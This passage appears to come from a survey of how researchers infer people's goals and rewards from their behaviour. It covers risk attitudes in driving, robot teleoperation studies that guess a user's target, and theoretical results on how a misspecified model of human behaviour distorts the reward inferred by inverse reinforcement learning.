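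- Twelve of the 17 people went for a 5 per cent chance of 25 points over a certain 2.
- Fifteen took 0.9 points, with a 5 per cent chance of 0.1 more, over 1.6 points with a 5 per cent chance of losing 10. The option they turned down was worth more on average.

A reward that is concave in points, so that each extra point adds less, would explain the second choice but not the first. Exaggerating the 5 per cent chance explains both. With γ at 0.67 and points taken at face value, the rare prize is worth 2.9, compared with 2 for the certain option, and the option with the rare loss is worth about 0.4, compared with 0.9 for its alternative. But the same weighting would make people build the unstable tower, because a 20 per cent chance would count as 26 per cent. Predicting the stable tower as well would require α to be below about 0.8. Some of these choices may also be arithmetic errors, since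 players had only two minutes per maze and Kwon and colleagues expected this to make them calculate roughly.

### Merging into a real roundabout

The value of 0.67 for γ comes from real traffic. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, studied 67 encounters between a car entering a roundabout and one already in it. The stakes were real, because the driver who misjudged the gap could crash. The model works in three steps:

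1. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward with four features (speed, acceleration, jerk and distance to the other car) from driving that doesn't involve the decision to merge.
2. A fixed formula gives the probability that the other car will yield, based on which car would reach the crossing point first.
3. A softmax over prospect-theory values predicts whether the entering car goes first. Only α and γ remain to be fitted.

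The fitted α was 0.98, so values were almost undistorted, and γ was 0.67. The model predicted 95.45 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 81.82 per cent for a rule that uses only the arrival times. These percentages match 21 and 18 out of 22, so the model may have predicted only three more decisions correctly than the rule did. A neural network scored 97 per cent when the researchers shuffled one-second frames from all the encounters, but 65 per cent when they kept whole encounters out of training.

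The comparison also omits the most important baseline, the same model with α and γ set to 1. The arrival-time rule has no reward, so the inferred reward could account for the whole improvement. The γ of 0.67 also doesn't establish that drivers misjudge probabilities. If the entering car would arrive three seconds later than the other, the formula gives a 5 per cent chance that the other car will yield, and the weighting raises this to 11 per cent. A formula that was less sensitive to arrival times would also have given about 11 per cent, so the fitted γ may reflect an error in the researchers' guess about the odds rather than a bias in the drivers. The model treats every outcome as a gain, so it can't test whether losses count for more than gains.

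### Simulated people with known attitudes

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, build prospect theory into a learning process. Their agent updates its estimate of an action's long-run value after each step, using the value function v to distort the difference between what happened and what it expected. The reference point therefore changes with experience, which is one way to define a loss partway through a task.

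Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the method on a small grid and on a passenger who decides whether to take a ride now or wait for a lower price. The prices and travel times came from ride-sharing data for Washington, but the passengers were simulated, so the study contains no human choices. The method recovered policies close to the true ones. In the most useful test, they generated 10,000 trajectories with a four-parameter prospect-theory agent and then fitted a different, one-parameter model of its attitude to risk. The average total variation distance between the true and fitted action probabilities rose from 0.015 to 0.054. The wrong model still found the agent's most probable path, so checking only that path would not have revealed the error.

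*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether wrong assumptions about users' attitudes to risk make the inferred reward less accurate. The learners inferred rewards from comparisons between robot movements that carried a small chance of a collision. When risk-sensitive users generated the comparisons, a learner that assumed prospect theory chose behaviour with substantially lower regret (loss of true reward) than one that assumed expected utility. The results are preliminary and don't show how many people have this attitude to risk.

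### Telling caution from its substitutes

Now suppose the walker takes the safe path 73 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, this means the gamble is worth −3 to them instead of −2. They may wrongly believe that the bad event has a probability of 0.75. They may know it is 0.5 but give a weight of 0.75 to whichever outcome is worse. Or they may have a curved reward, in which every unit of loss beyond 2 counts twice, so that −4 counts as −6.

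All three walkers behave identically in the original choice, but two changes to the gamble distinguish them. The first swaps the payoffs, so that the event that brought −4 now brings 0, and the second halves all the payoffs. The table shows how often each walker would take the safe path.

| Walker | Original gamble | Payoffs swapped | Payoffs halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about the event | 73% | 27% | 62% |
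| Extra weight on the worse outcome | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Curved reward | 73% | 73% | 50% |

Swapping which event is bad can distinguish a false belief from caution, because the belief stays attached to the same event while caution follows the bad outcome. Singh and colleagues describe a classic example, the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the known urn when red wins $10, and they still prefer it when black does. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but an aversion to unknown odds does. The driving game could have included a similar test by changing which of the leader's manoeuvres was dangerous.

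Temperature adds a further ambiguity. A walker with a temperature of 0.5 and a weight of only 0.625 on the worse outcome would also choose the safe path 73 per cent of the time. Choices between certain outcomes can distinguish the two explanations, because they involve no risk. If the choice is between a certain −2 and a certain −3, the walker chooses −2 in 73 per cent of cases at temperature 1 and in 88 per cent at 0.5.

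*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares the risky choices of language models with those of 360 paid participants, who made a set of choices between gambles. Its prospect-theory model has separate parameters for risk preference, loss aversion, probability weighting and decisiveness (an inverse temperature). But the analysis treats all the participants as one population. If half of them always played safe and half always gambled, the model would estimate low decisiveness even though each person chose consistently.

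### Losses that don't hurt

The experiments with known payoffs used imaginary fines, points or simulated collisions. When Kwon and colleagues made one option at the yellow light much better than the other, 93 per cent of answers favoured it. This shows that people understood the task and took the payoffs into account, but they might treat a real $500 fine differently. A driver who follows closely in the simulator may be comfortable with risk, or may just not worry about a simulated crash.

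Findings from small stakes may also not hold for large ones. Singh and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that when expected utility explains caution through curved rewards, even slight caution over moderate sums implies absurd caution over large ones. Coherent risk measures avoid this by assuming that attitudes stay the same when all the costs grow in proportion, so a driver who is slightly cautious about losing points would be equally cautious about losing a car. None of these studies tested that assumption by giving the same people the same task with different stakes. The roundabout study involved real danger, but the researchers had to infer both the reward and the odds.

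## Experiments in which the person's goal is known

Kim and colleagues compared two inferred rewards but couldn't tell which was closer to what the players wanted. It is easier to check an inferred goal when the experimenter has set the real one, for example by telling someone which cup to pick up. Most experiments of this kind come from robotics. Robot arms are awkward to steer with joysticks, body movements or brain implants, and the robot can help if it can predict what the person is reaching for. Engineers call this shared autonomy.

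The goals in these experiments are simple. The robot is given a short list of objects, and the researchers hand-code the reward for reaching each one, usually as a penalty on distance. A correct guess shows that the model can choose from this list, but not that it could recover how much someone cares about speed, comfort and safety.

### From commands to objects

The robot runs the soft-optimal model in reverse, as Ziebart and colleagues did to guess taxi drivers' destinations. The probability of object g depends on how likely a soft-optimal person reaching for it would be to give the same commands:

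P(g | u₁ … uₜ) ∝ P(g) Πₖ exp( Q_g(xₖ,uₖ) − V_g(xₖ) )

Here xₖ is the position of the arm at step k, uₖ is the person's command and the temperature is 1.

An arm with six or seven joints has too many positions for anyone to solve the soft Bellman equation exactly. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, therefore used the Laplace approximation. If the cost has the same curvature everywhere, the cost of the best path can stand in for the soft value. If every object also has the same kind of cost, the result is the formula for taxi destinations with that substitution:

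P(g | S → U) ∝ P(g) exp( C(S → g) − C(U → g) )

where S is the starting position, U is the current one and C is the cost of the best path. Suppose C is distance, and a hand starts 10 units from a bottle and 5 from a cup. After moving 4 units straight towards the bottle, it is 6 units from the bottle and 4.1 from the cup. The cup is nearer, but the hand has come 4 units closer to the bottle and only 0.9 closer to the cup, so the formula favours the bottle by about 23 to 1.

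This shortcut removes the difference between the full soft-optimal model and the related model that assumes no errors after the current step. The teleoperation experiments therefore mainly test whether people head for their goals fairly efficiently, and provide little evidence about which softmax model describes their errors.

### Does the path reveal the object?

Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to grasp the farther of two objects with a robot that copied their arm movements. They then tried to identify the target from the recorded movements, using either the formula above, with squared speed as the cost, or the rule that the target is the object closest to the hand. The formula identified the target for a significantly larger share of the movement (p < 0.001).

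The choice of targets put the closest-object rule at a disadvantage. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that a fairer mix would have raised its success rate by almost 50 percentage points, but that the formula would still have done better. Their estimate doesn't account for the formula sometimes doing worse with near targets. Suppose a cup is 5 units straight ahead and a bottle is 5 units behind it. A person reaching for the cup moves 4 units forward and strays 1 unit to the side. With distance as the cost, the formula gives the bottle a probability of 0.58, because straying to the side adds less distance to the path to a farther object. Dragan and Srinivasa found this bias when they moved the objects in their recorded scenes, and suggest favouring the nearer object when two are in line.

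A more basic problem is that people don't always take the most direct path. Some participants moved one joint at a time, which presumably made the task easier to think about. A similar habit on a flat table can lead the model to infer the wrong target. For example, the target might be 6 units to the right and 8 units ahead, with another object 10 units to the right. If the operator moves directly to the target, the model rates it as the more likely goal from the start. If the operator moves right first and then ahead, the model gives the target a probability of only 0.02 when the hand reaches the corner, and it rates the other object as more likely until the hand has covered 9 of its 14 units.

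Changing the temperature wouldn't help here, because the same object remains the most probable under this approximation. A model of how people divide up the movement would predict the operator's commands much better and identify the target sooner, but by the end both models would give the same object the highest probability.

### What a wrong guess costs

Dragan and Srinivasa also measured how much the robot's guess matters. In half the tasks they gave the robot the correct target, and in the other half they made it start with the wrong object. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong guess added 30.1 seconds, and placing the target at the edge of the person's reach added 22.9 seconds.

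Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid form of help, which never fully took control, with an aggressive form that took over once the robot's confidence passed a threshold. The aggressive form was 19.4 seconds slower overall, but the robot was wrong far more often than a useful robot would be. They estimate that aggressive help saves time if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of tasks.

Participants mostly preferred whichever form of help was faster for them, with a correlation of 0.66 between preference and time. On easy tasks where the robot was right, some preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that the amount of help should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user.

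People also moved less precisely when the robot helped aggressively, and the methods then identified the target for a smaller share of the movement (p < 0.01). A model that fits unassisted movements well may therefore fit worse once a robot acts on the model's predictions.

### Operators who let the robot drive

A robot needn't settle on one object before it helps. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had the robot choose the action a with the lowest average cost over all the objects:

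Q(b,a,u) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x,a,u)

Here b(g) is the current probability of object g, and Q_g is the cost of taking action a now and then acting optimally for g. The method is called "hindsight optimisation" because it assumes that the goal will become clear after the next step. If two objects lie ahead, the robot moves forward even when it cannot tell which one the person wants.

Ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup using this system and a standard one, which guessed a single object and helped more as the hand got closer to it. They were faster with the new system (p = 0.006) and gave less joystick input (p = 0.021). Yet they tended to prefer the standard one, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (standard) to 7 (new), although the difference from neutral wasn't significant. Both systems inferred the goal in the same way, so the experiment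 shows the value of using a whole distribution over goals but doesn't test how accurate that distribution is.

The recordings contradict the model's assumption that people steer as if the robot weren't helping. Some who liked the new system let the robot do most of the moving and corrected it only when it was heading for the wrong object. One of them never used the joystick in one of the three directions, because the robot always moved the right way in that direction by itself. Others often pushed against the robot, even when it was moving just as it would have if it had known the target, apparently because they wanted to reach the object in a different way.

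In this system, the probability that each object is the goal stays the same when the person gives no input. But if someone has learned to correct the robot only when necessary, doing nothing means that the robot is going the right way. A better model of the person would include what they expect the robot to do. Javdani and colleagues propose treating the interaction as a game between the person and the robot.

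Javdani and colleagues scored only the person's commands at each position, because the start-and-end formula assumes that the person produced the whole movement. If the robot guesses the cup and moves towards it, that formula counts the robot's own movement as evidence for the cup, and the robot grows more confident without learning anything.

### An arm controlled from the brain

Goal inference can still work when the commands are very noisy. In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015), two people with tetraplegia controlled a robot arm through electrodes in the brain. In one test, the experimenter told the second participant which of two blocks to grasp. The blocks were 10 to 31 centimetres apart, and the robot inferred the target using the start-and-end formula with distance as the cost. The participant lifted the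 correct block in 32 of 36 trials, taking 17.6 seconds on average. Only one of the four failures came from a wrong guess about the target.

The guesses were good enough to be useful. But Muelling and colleagues didn't compare them with a simpler method's guesses, and the closest-object rule would have picked the correct block too once the hand reached it. The number of successes also doesn't show how early the robot identified the block.

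In tests with a single object, neither participant could move it to a raised platform in any of 15 attempts without the robot's help. With help, one succeeded 13 times and the other 8 times. Their average difficulty ratings, out of 10, fell from 8.8 to 2.4 and from 7.8 to 3.2. The robot didn't have to choose between objects, so the gains came from steadying the arm, choosing a grip and controlling the hand.

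Much of the noise in this experiment came from the difficulty of reading movements from brain activity, but the formula models it as imprecision in the person's pursuit of the goal. This matters little when guessing only which of two blocks the person wants, because erratic errors tend to cancel out over a whole movement. A habit of moving along one axis at a time could distort the guess more than a larger amount of random noise, because it biases the guess in the same direction throughout the first part of the movement.

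### People who change their minds

Operators may also switch goals halfway. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, allowed for this with a filter:

bₜ(g) ∝ P(oₜ | g) Σ_g′ P(g | g′) bₜ₋₁(g′)

where oₜ is what the robot observes at time t and P(g | g′) is the probability of switching from goal g′ to goal g. They set the total probability of a switch to 0.1 at each step.

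Allowing for a small probability that the person switches goals lets a model detect a change much sooner. Suppose the person wants either a cup or a bowl, and each command towards one is three times as probable if they want it as if they want the other. After ten commands towards the cup, a model that assumes a fixed goal favours the cup by 59,049 to 1. If the person then changes their mind, it takes ten commands towards the bowl to bring the odds back to even. The filter, which allows for switching, never gives the cup a probability above about 0.95, and it favours the bowl after two commands towards it.

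Jain and Argall tested two versions. The simpler one used only the arm's distance to each object. The other added a softmax rule for the person's commands. A command's value depended on how closely its direction matched that of an automatic controller heading for the object. They compared both versions with the closest-object rule and the start-and-end formula.

Twelve people who had never used a robot arm completed four tasks with one. Their joystick moved three axes at a time, so they had to switch modes to use all six. The experimenters knew the goals and recorded when a participant switched goals. The closest-object rule identified the goal for the smallest share of the time (p < 0.001). The start-and-end formula did best when the goal stayed the same, and the filter with the command model did best when the goal changed, but neither lead was significant.

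The methods differed more clearly in the probabilities they gave. When people changed their minds, the start-and-end formula often gave a high probability to the wrong object, and its log loss was significantly worse than that of the filter with the command model (p < 0.01). This log loss measures the probability that the model gave to the true goal, while in most of the earlier studies it measured the probability given to the person's actions. Jain and Argall chose the temperature that gave the best predictions of goals in a pilot experiment, so it needn't match the randomness of people's commands.

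None of these four teleoperation experiments reports how well the model predicted the commands themselves. They show that a rough model can often identify the goal, but they can't show whether models that fit people's actions better also infer their goals better.

Participants finished sooner with either version of the filter than without help (p < 0.001), and sooner with the command model than with the simpler version (p < 0.05). However, they were beginners who worked first without help, then with the simpler version and then with the command model, so practice could explain part of both improvements.

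### Human observers make mistakes too

Jain and Argall also asked the twelve participants to guess goals. The participants watched the robot repeat 30 movements that an expert had made with the joystick, and named which of the two to four objects in the scene it was heading for. They could change their answer at any time or say that they weren't sure.

The filter with the command model was correct for a larger share of the time than the participants were, but this doesn't necessarily mean it was better at interpreting the movements. Participants often said they weren't sure, while the filter counted as confident whenever its first choice was more than 30 percentage points ahead of its second. People may want stronger evidence before naming an object aloud, and with a stricter threshold the filter would have counted as confident less often too.

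The comparison shows why a model's predictions should be checked against the person's real goal rather than observers' guesses. If Jain and Argall had used the observers' answers as the standard, the filter's answer would have counted as wrong each time it was right and the observers weren't. The opposite error is also possible. When the operator moves right before moving ahead, an observer may well expect them to take the object on the right, as the soft-optimal model predicts. The model's answer would then count as correct even though it and the observer's guess were both wrong.

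We can tell whether a model inferred a person's goal correctly only by comparing its inference with the goal the person was assigned or stated. Agreement between the model and human observers is instead useful evidence about how people infer each other's goals. It could also matter in robot design, since a robot that makes the same mistakes as a human helper may be easier to understand.

### Goals missing from the list

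In all these experiments, the correct object was on the robot's list. According to *SARI* (2022), if a person steers towards a fridge that isn't on the list, existing methods treat this as a mistake and guide the arm to one of the known tasks.

This happens because Bayes' theorem compares the listed goals only with each other. Suppose the person's movement so far is 6 units longer than necessary for someone who wants the cup, and 8 units longer than necessary for someone who wants the bowl. The model assigns the cup a probability of 0.88 and the bowl 0.12. It would assign the same probabilities if the detours were 0 and 2 units, although the cup would then explain the movement perfectly.

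In this situation, the fit to the person's actions shows a problem that the goal probabilities don't. Commands that are improbable under every listed goal suggest that the list is incomplete or that the model of the person is wrong. Fisac and colleagues' method of re-estimating the temperature would lower the model's confidence after such commands, but the model still couldn't identify the fridge as the goal.

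*SARI* addresses the problem by learning from repetition. People who rely on an assistive arm use it for months or years, so the robot can learn to recognise tasks that nobody programmed, including continuous skills such as opening a door. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) instead revises the list of likely goals as the situation changes. It calls the choice of these goals critical, because the robot still assumes that the true goal is among them.

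### Too many ways to go right

People can also show a robot what they want by demonstrating a whole movement. The usual model then applies the softmax rule to complete trajectories. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that trajectories that hardly differ distort the prediction, as overlapping roads do in models of route choice.

Suppose an arm can pass an obstacle by one trajectory on the left or an equally good one on the right. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand trajectory lowers the predicted probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.25.

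This distorts the inferred reward as well as the prediction. If people go left half the time, the model with four trajectories can match them only by adding a bonus of log 3, or about 1.1 units, for going left, which implies a preference that people don't have.

The correction is called LESS, for "limiting errors due to similar selections". It divides the weight of each trajectory ξ by the amount of similarity it has to all the trajectories, itself included:

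P(ξ) ∝ exp( R(ξ) ) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ,ξ′)

The similarity s is 1 for trajectories that are practically the same and 0 for unrelated ones. In the example, the sum is 1 for the trajectory on the left and 3 for each one on the right, which restores the even split.

Deciding which trajectories count as similar is hard. Three movements might follow nearly the same path in space, but one might carry a cup of coffee over a laptop. If s measures only distance in space, the correction treats all three as one option, while a person would see an important difference. The number of options can also matter, because people may want to keep their options open, as the gem collectors seemed to. The correction makes most sense when the extra trajectories come from how the researcher divided the space.

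### Plans that fail

A robot arm needs little planning to reach for a cup, but a person solving a puzzle with locked doors can pursue a goal sensibly and still make it impossible to achieve. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) replaces the noisy actor of the soft-optimal model with a planner that searches for a limited time, carries out the partial plan and then searches again.

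The inference follows the same pattern:

1. It starts with many hypotheses, each of which combines a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it.
2. When the person acts, hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight.
3. A hypothesis whose plan has run out gets a new stretch of plan from another limited search.

The method saves a lot of computation because it doesn't require a complete plan for every goal in advance. It can also account for backtracking and for mistakes that can't be undone.

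For example, a person who has been walking towards a blue gem uses their only key on a door that turns out to lead nowhere. Opening the door leaves them 10 units worse off if they want the blue gem, which they can no longer reach, and 1 unit worse off if they want a red gem, which doesn't require the key. At temperature 1, a soft-optimal person would open the door with a probability of 0.00005 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Opening the door is therefore about 5,900 times as likely if they want the red gem, which would outweigh almost any earlier evidence. If there is instead a 30 per cent chance that a person who wants the blue gem stops planning before noticing the problem, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and the earlier steps towards the blue gem determine which goal is more likely.

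A higher temperature would also weaken the model's conclusion, but it would make every other action less informative. The limited planner allows only for mistakes that more planning would have prevented. This is an advantage if people's mistakes are of that kind, but a model that adjusts only the length of the search would misattribute mistakes caused by a false belief about the door, which longer planning wouldn't have prevented.

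*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) is about people who lack information or whose choices conflict over time. Inconsistency complicates any experiment with a known goal, because the option a person prefers can change along the way. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of steps to it, and a library worth 10 is four steps beyond a pub worth 4. Five steps before the pub, the discounted values are 1.0 for the library and 0.67 for the pub, so the person sets off for the library. At the pub door, the values are 2 for the library and 4 for the pub, so the person goes into the pub instead.

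The correct answer is the library if the experimenter asked for the goal at the start, and the pub if the experimenter asked at the door. As with the planning cut-off, no fixed discount factor can reproduce this switch. Researchers who test a model of inconsistent people therefore need to say which answer it should recover, and a robot designed to help has to make the same choice.

### How much weight to give each kind of evidence

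In the experiments described so far, the inferred goal was one item on a list. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines how the assumed temperature affects the accuracy of a learned reward. It uses simulations and a study in which people gave several kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons between two options. Researchers usually assume the same temperature for every kind of feedback. Estimating it from data for each kind gave more accurate rewards, even when people's errors were systematic and didn't follow the softmax rule.

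Assuming too low a temperature was especially harmful. Suppose a person prefers one of two objects by 1 unit and chooses at temperature 1, so they pick the better one 73 per cent of the time. After a single choice, a model that assumes a temperature of 0.2 assigns a 99.3 per cent probability to the person preferring the object they chose, but in 27 per cent of cases they prefer the other one. The model's average log loss for the true preference is 1.35 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each object a probability of 50 per cent. A model with the right temperature has a loss of 0.58. Both models always favour the chosen object, so their losses differ only because of how much probability they give it.

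The temperature can also change which preference is inferred when a model combines different kinds of feedback. Suppose two clumsy demonstrations suggest that a person prefers a short path, while one careful comparison suggests that they prefer a smooth one. If the two preferences differ by 1 unit in each case, each piece of evidence shifts the log-odds by the inverse of its temperature. With a temperature of 1 for everything, the demonstrations shift the log-odds by 2 in total and the comparison by 1, so the short path is inferred. With a temperature of 2 for the demonstrations and 0.5 for the comparison, the shifts are 1 and 2, so the smooth path is inferred instead.

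This is some of the most direct evidence that describing people's choices better can lead to a better inferred reward. But it concerns the temperature of each kind of feedback, and doesn't show that a separate temperature for each person would help as much. Jain and Argall planned to fit a temperature for each user, which seems worthwhile for people with very different motor abilities.

The study also found that when people act very suboptimally, comparisons reveal more about the reward than demonstrations do, even if the temperature is the same for both. Someone who struggles to steer a robot arm may therefore show what they want better by choosing between two movements that the robot has made.

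## Theory and simulation on how a wrong model of behaviour distorts the inferred reward

A model can predict a person's choices perfectly and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between going left and going right. Going left gives a reward of 1 now and −3 at the next step, and going right gives 0. The researcher knows the immediate rewards but has to infer the later one. A person who looks only one step ahead considers only the immediate reward and, at temperature 1, goes left with probability 0.73. A full-horizon model fitted to these choices reproduces that probability exactly, but with an estimated later reward of 0 instead of −3. More data from the same choice would only confirm this estimate.

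Suppose the penalty moves to the first step, so that going left loses 2 units immediately. The person notices and goes left with probability 0.12, but the model still predicts 0.73. The mistaken reward could do harm even with the penalty in its original place, because an assistance program that used it would send the person left every time, leaving them 2 units worse off than going right.

### Goals and planning methods can trade places

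Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. Researchers observe only the policy. Cao and colleagues proved that any behaviour is soft-optimal for some reward. If the planner is also unconstrained, every reward is compatible with the observed behaviour, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

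The obvious reply is that nobody would believe in such a planner, and that researchers should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. By this measure, some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes whatever pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
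- a planner that takes whatever pays least at once, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

Each of these pairs needs only a few lines of code on top of a description of the behaviour. No pair can be much shorter than that description, because every pair has to generate the behaviour. A realistic account also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, so it is probably longer. This last claim is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree, even with themselves, about which choices are rational.

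Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. Reversing the sign of every reward, every value and the temperature still satisfies the soft-optimal equations. The reversed model describes a person with a temperature of −1 who hates what they seem to like and usually picks what they hate most. This person would act like an ordinary soft-optimal person in every environment, so watching them in new environments wouldn't help distinguish the two.

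Using a positive temperature therefore means assuming that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because observation alone can't establish them. Few people would object to this one, but the full horizon in the left-or-right example is also a normative assumption, and it is much easier to doubt.

### Which wrong assumptions do no harm

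If some assumption is unavoidable, it matters how wrong it can be before the inferred reward goes wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer. Let f be the model that the researcher assumes and g the way the person really behaves, so that each turns a reward into a policy. Then f tolerates g if four conditions hold:

1. If f with reward R₁ gives the same policy as g with reward R₂, then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
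2. If f gives the same policy for two rewards, those rewards are equivalent, so the inference would work if f were right.
3. f can produce every policy that g can.
4. f and g differ.

The first condition matters most: the reward the researcher infers, R₁, must agree with the reward the person acts on, R₂. The left-or-right example breaks this condition, because a person who plans over the full horizon and has no later cost behaves identically to a person who plans only one step ahead and has a later cost of 3, even though their interests are opposite.

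"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or only that they have the same best policies. The table shows which errors each of three common models tolerates under each meaning, assuming the researcher knows the person's policy exactly and any reward is possible.

| Assumed model | To get the ranking of all policies right | To get the best policies right |
|---|---|---|
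| Perfectly optimal behaviour | Nothing | Nothing |
| Softmax over optimal values | A wrong temperature | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best actions are the likeliest |
| Soft-optimal behaviour | A wrong temperature | Some other behaviour, with no simple description |

These conditions are necessary and sufficient. A researcher who assumes soft-optimality and wants the full ranking can therefore tolerate a wrong temperature, because it only rescales the inferred reward, but no other error in the model. A wrong temperature did cause harm in the robotics studies, but there the data were scarce or the model had to combine several kinds of feedback.

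The softmax over optimal values has the more generous entry in the last column because a soft-optimal person doesn't always favour the best action. Suppose one action leads to a state with a single option worth 0.5, and another leads to a state with two options worth 0 each. At temperature 1 the second state has a soft value of log 2, or 0.69, so a soft-optimal person chooses the action leading to it 55 per cent of the time. A researcher who assumes soft-optimality would therefore misread someone who favours the better action.

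### Tiny errors in the discount factor

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far apart two rewards are instead of only testing whether they are equivalent. Skalse and Abate strip each reward of everything that can't affect the ranking of policies, rescale what is left to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between the results. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can't be guaranteed to stay below any threshold under 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two. This disproves Skalse and Abate's 2022 presumption that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a roughly correct reward.

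A wrong discount factor can distort the inferred reward enough to reverse the advice based on it. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.99 can borrow 100 now and repay 100.51 at the next step. The loan is worth 100 − 0.99 × 100.51, or about 0.5, to them, and at temperature 1 they accept it 62 per cent of the time. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and infers the disutility of the repayment from that acceptance rate will estimate it at 101.53 instead of 100.51. If an adviser then combines this estimate with the correct discount factor, the loan appears to be worth about −0.5, and the adviser recommends turning it down.

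The discount factor was off by only about 1 per cent, but this reversed the preference because the loan consists of two large sums that nearly cancel. With a loan of 10,000, assuming a discount factor of 0.9899 would also reverse it. Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect. A gamble with an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 is worth nothing on average, but a researcher who puts the chance of winning at 50.1 per cent would value it at 2.

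This worst-case result shows that some rewards lead to large errors, but not that typical rewards do. A commuter choosing between two streets does not face huge gains and losses that offset each other. Large errors are more plausible for investments, training or medical treatment, where people make a large sacrifice now for a large benefit later.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also proves that a small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. For example, if going left is worth 0.01 more than going right, a soft-optimal person goes left 50.25 per cent of the time. If it is worth 0.01 less, they go left 49.75 per cent of the time. Skalse and Abate accept that their proof shows this problem only for rewards very close to zero,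 which they consider unlikely in practice.

The distance rescales every reward to the same length, so it counts this reversal as the largest possible error, although the person would lose only 0.01 by following the wrong advice. Excluding small rewards isn't quite enough to avoid the problem, because a large reward can still hardly affect any choice, for example if it is 100 whatever the person does.

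### Does a closer model give a closer reward?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether better models of people lead to better inferred rewards. They first show that a model can be very close to a person's real behaviour and still lead the researcher to a badly wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, such as steering, any set of demonstrations and any required level of closeness, there is a possible person whose behaviour the model matches that closely, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration. Unusual actions in the data don't cause this error, because every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

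The counterexample changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. Suppose the data show a driver turning the wheel by 3.127 degrees. We can then imagine a driver who especially likes 3.127 degrees, but not 3.126 or 3.128. This preference hardly changes the driver's overall behaviour, but it can completely change which reward makes the data most probable. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist, which seems right.

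Their good news requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. If θ stands for the numbers that define the reward, the log-probability of every action has to curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least some constant c. Roughly, this means that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward grows can't become more attractive again as the reward grows further. If this holds for both the real person and the assumed model, then

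expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, over the states the person visits.

The bound can be loose. For a softmax choice between two options at temperature 1, where θ is the difference in their values and p is the probability of choosing one of them, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that occurs. If θ stays between −1 and 1, c is 0.20, and a divergence of 0.01 nats allows an error of up to 0.32. If θ can reach 5 in either direction, c falls to 0.007, and the same divergence allows an error of up to 1.7. Improving the model lowers this upper limit, but the error itself could rise for a while beneath it, so the bound does not strictly support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that improving the model will steadily improve the reward.

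There is also a catch in how the theorem defines a better model. D compares the person with the model at the true reward, before any fitting. In the left-or-right example, the full-horizon model with the true cost of 3 predicts 0.12 where the person's real probability is 0.73, a divergence of 1.0 nats. Once the researcher fits the cost, the divergence is zero. The log loss in studies of drivers and pedestrians is the kind that researchers measure after fitting the reward, so an improvement in it doesn't mean that D has fallen. To measure D, they need to know the true reward, as they do in some games. (The theorem doesn't cover the example itself, because the short-sighted person's choices don't depend on the later cost at all.)

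Hong and colleagues tested the idea on grid worlds and the Lunar Lander game. With various simulated biases, small errors in the model of behaviour didn't lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They found the same with a bias derived from recordings of real people. This is the most encouraging evidence among the studies here, and one of the few results that involve human data.

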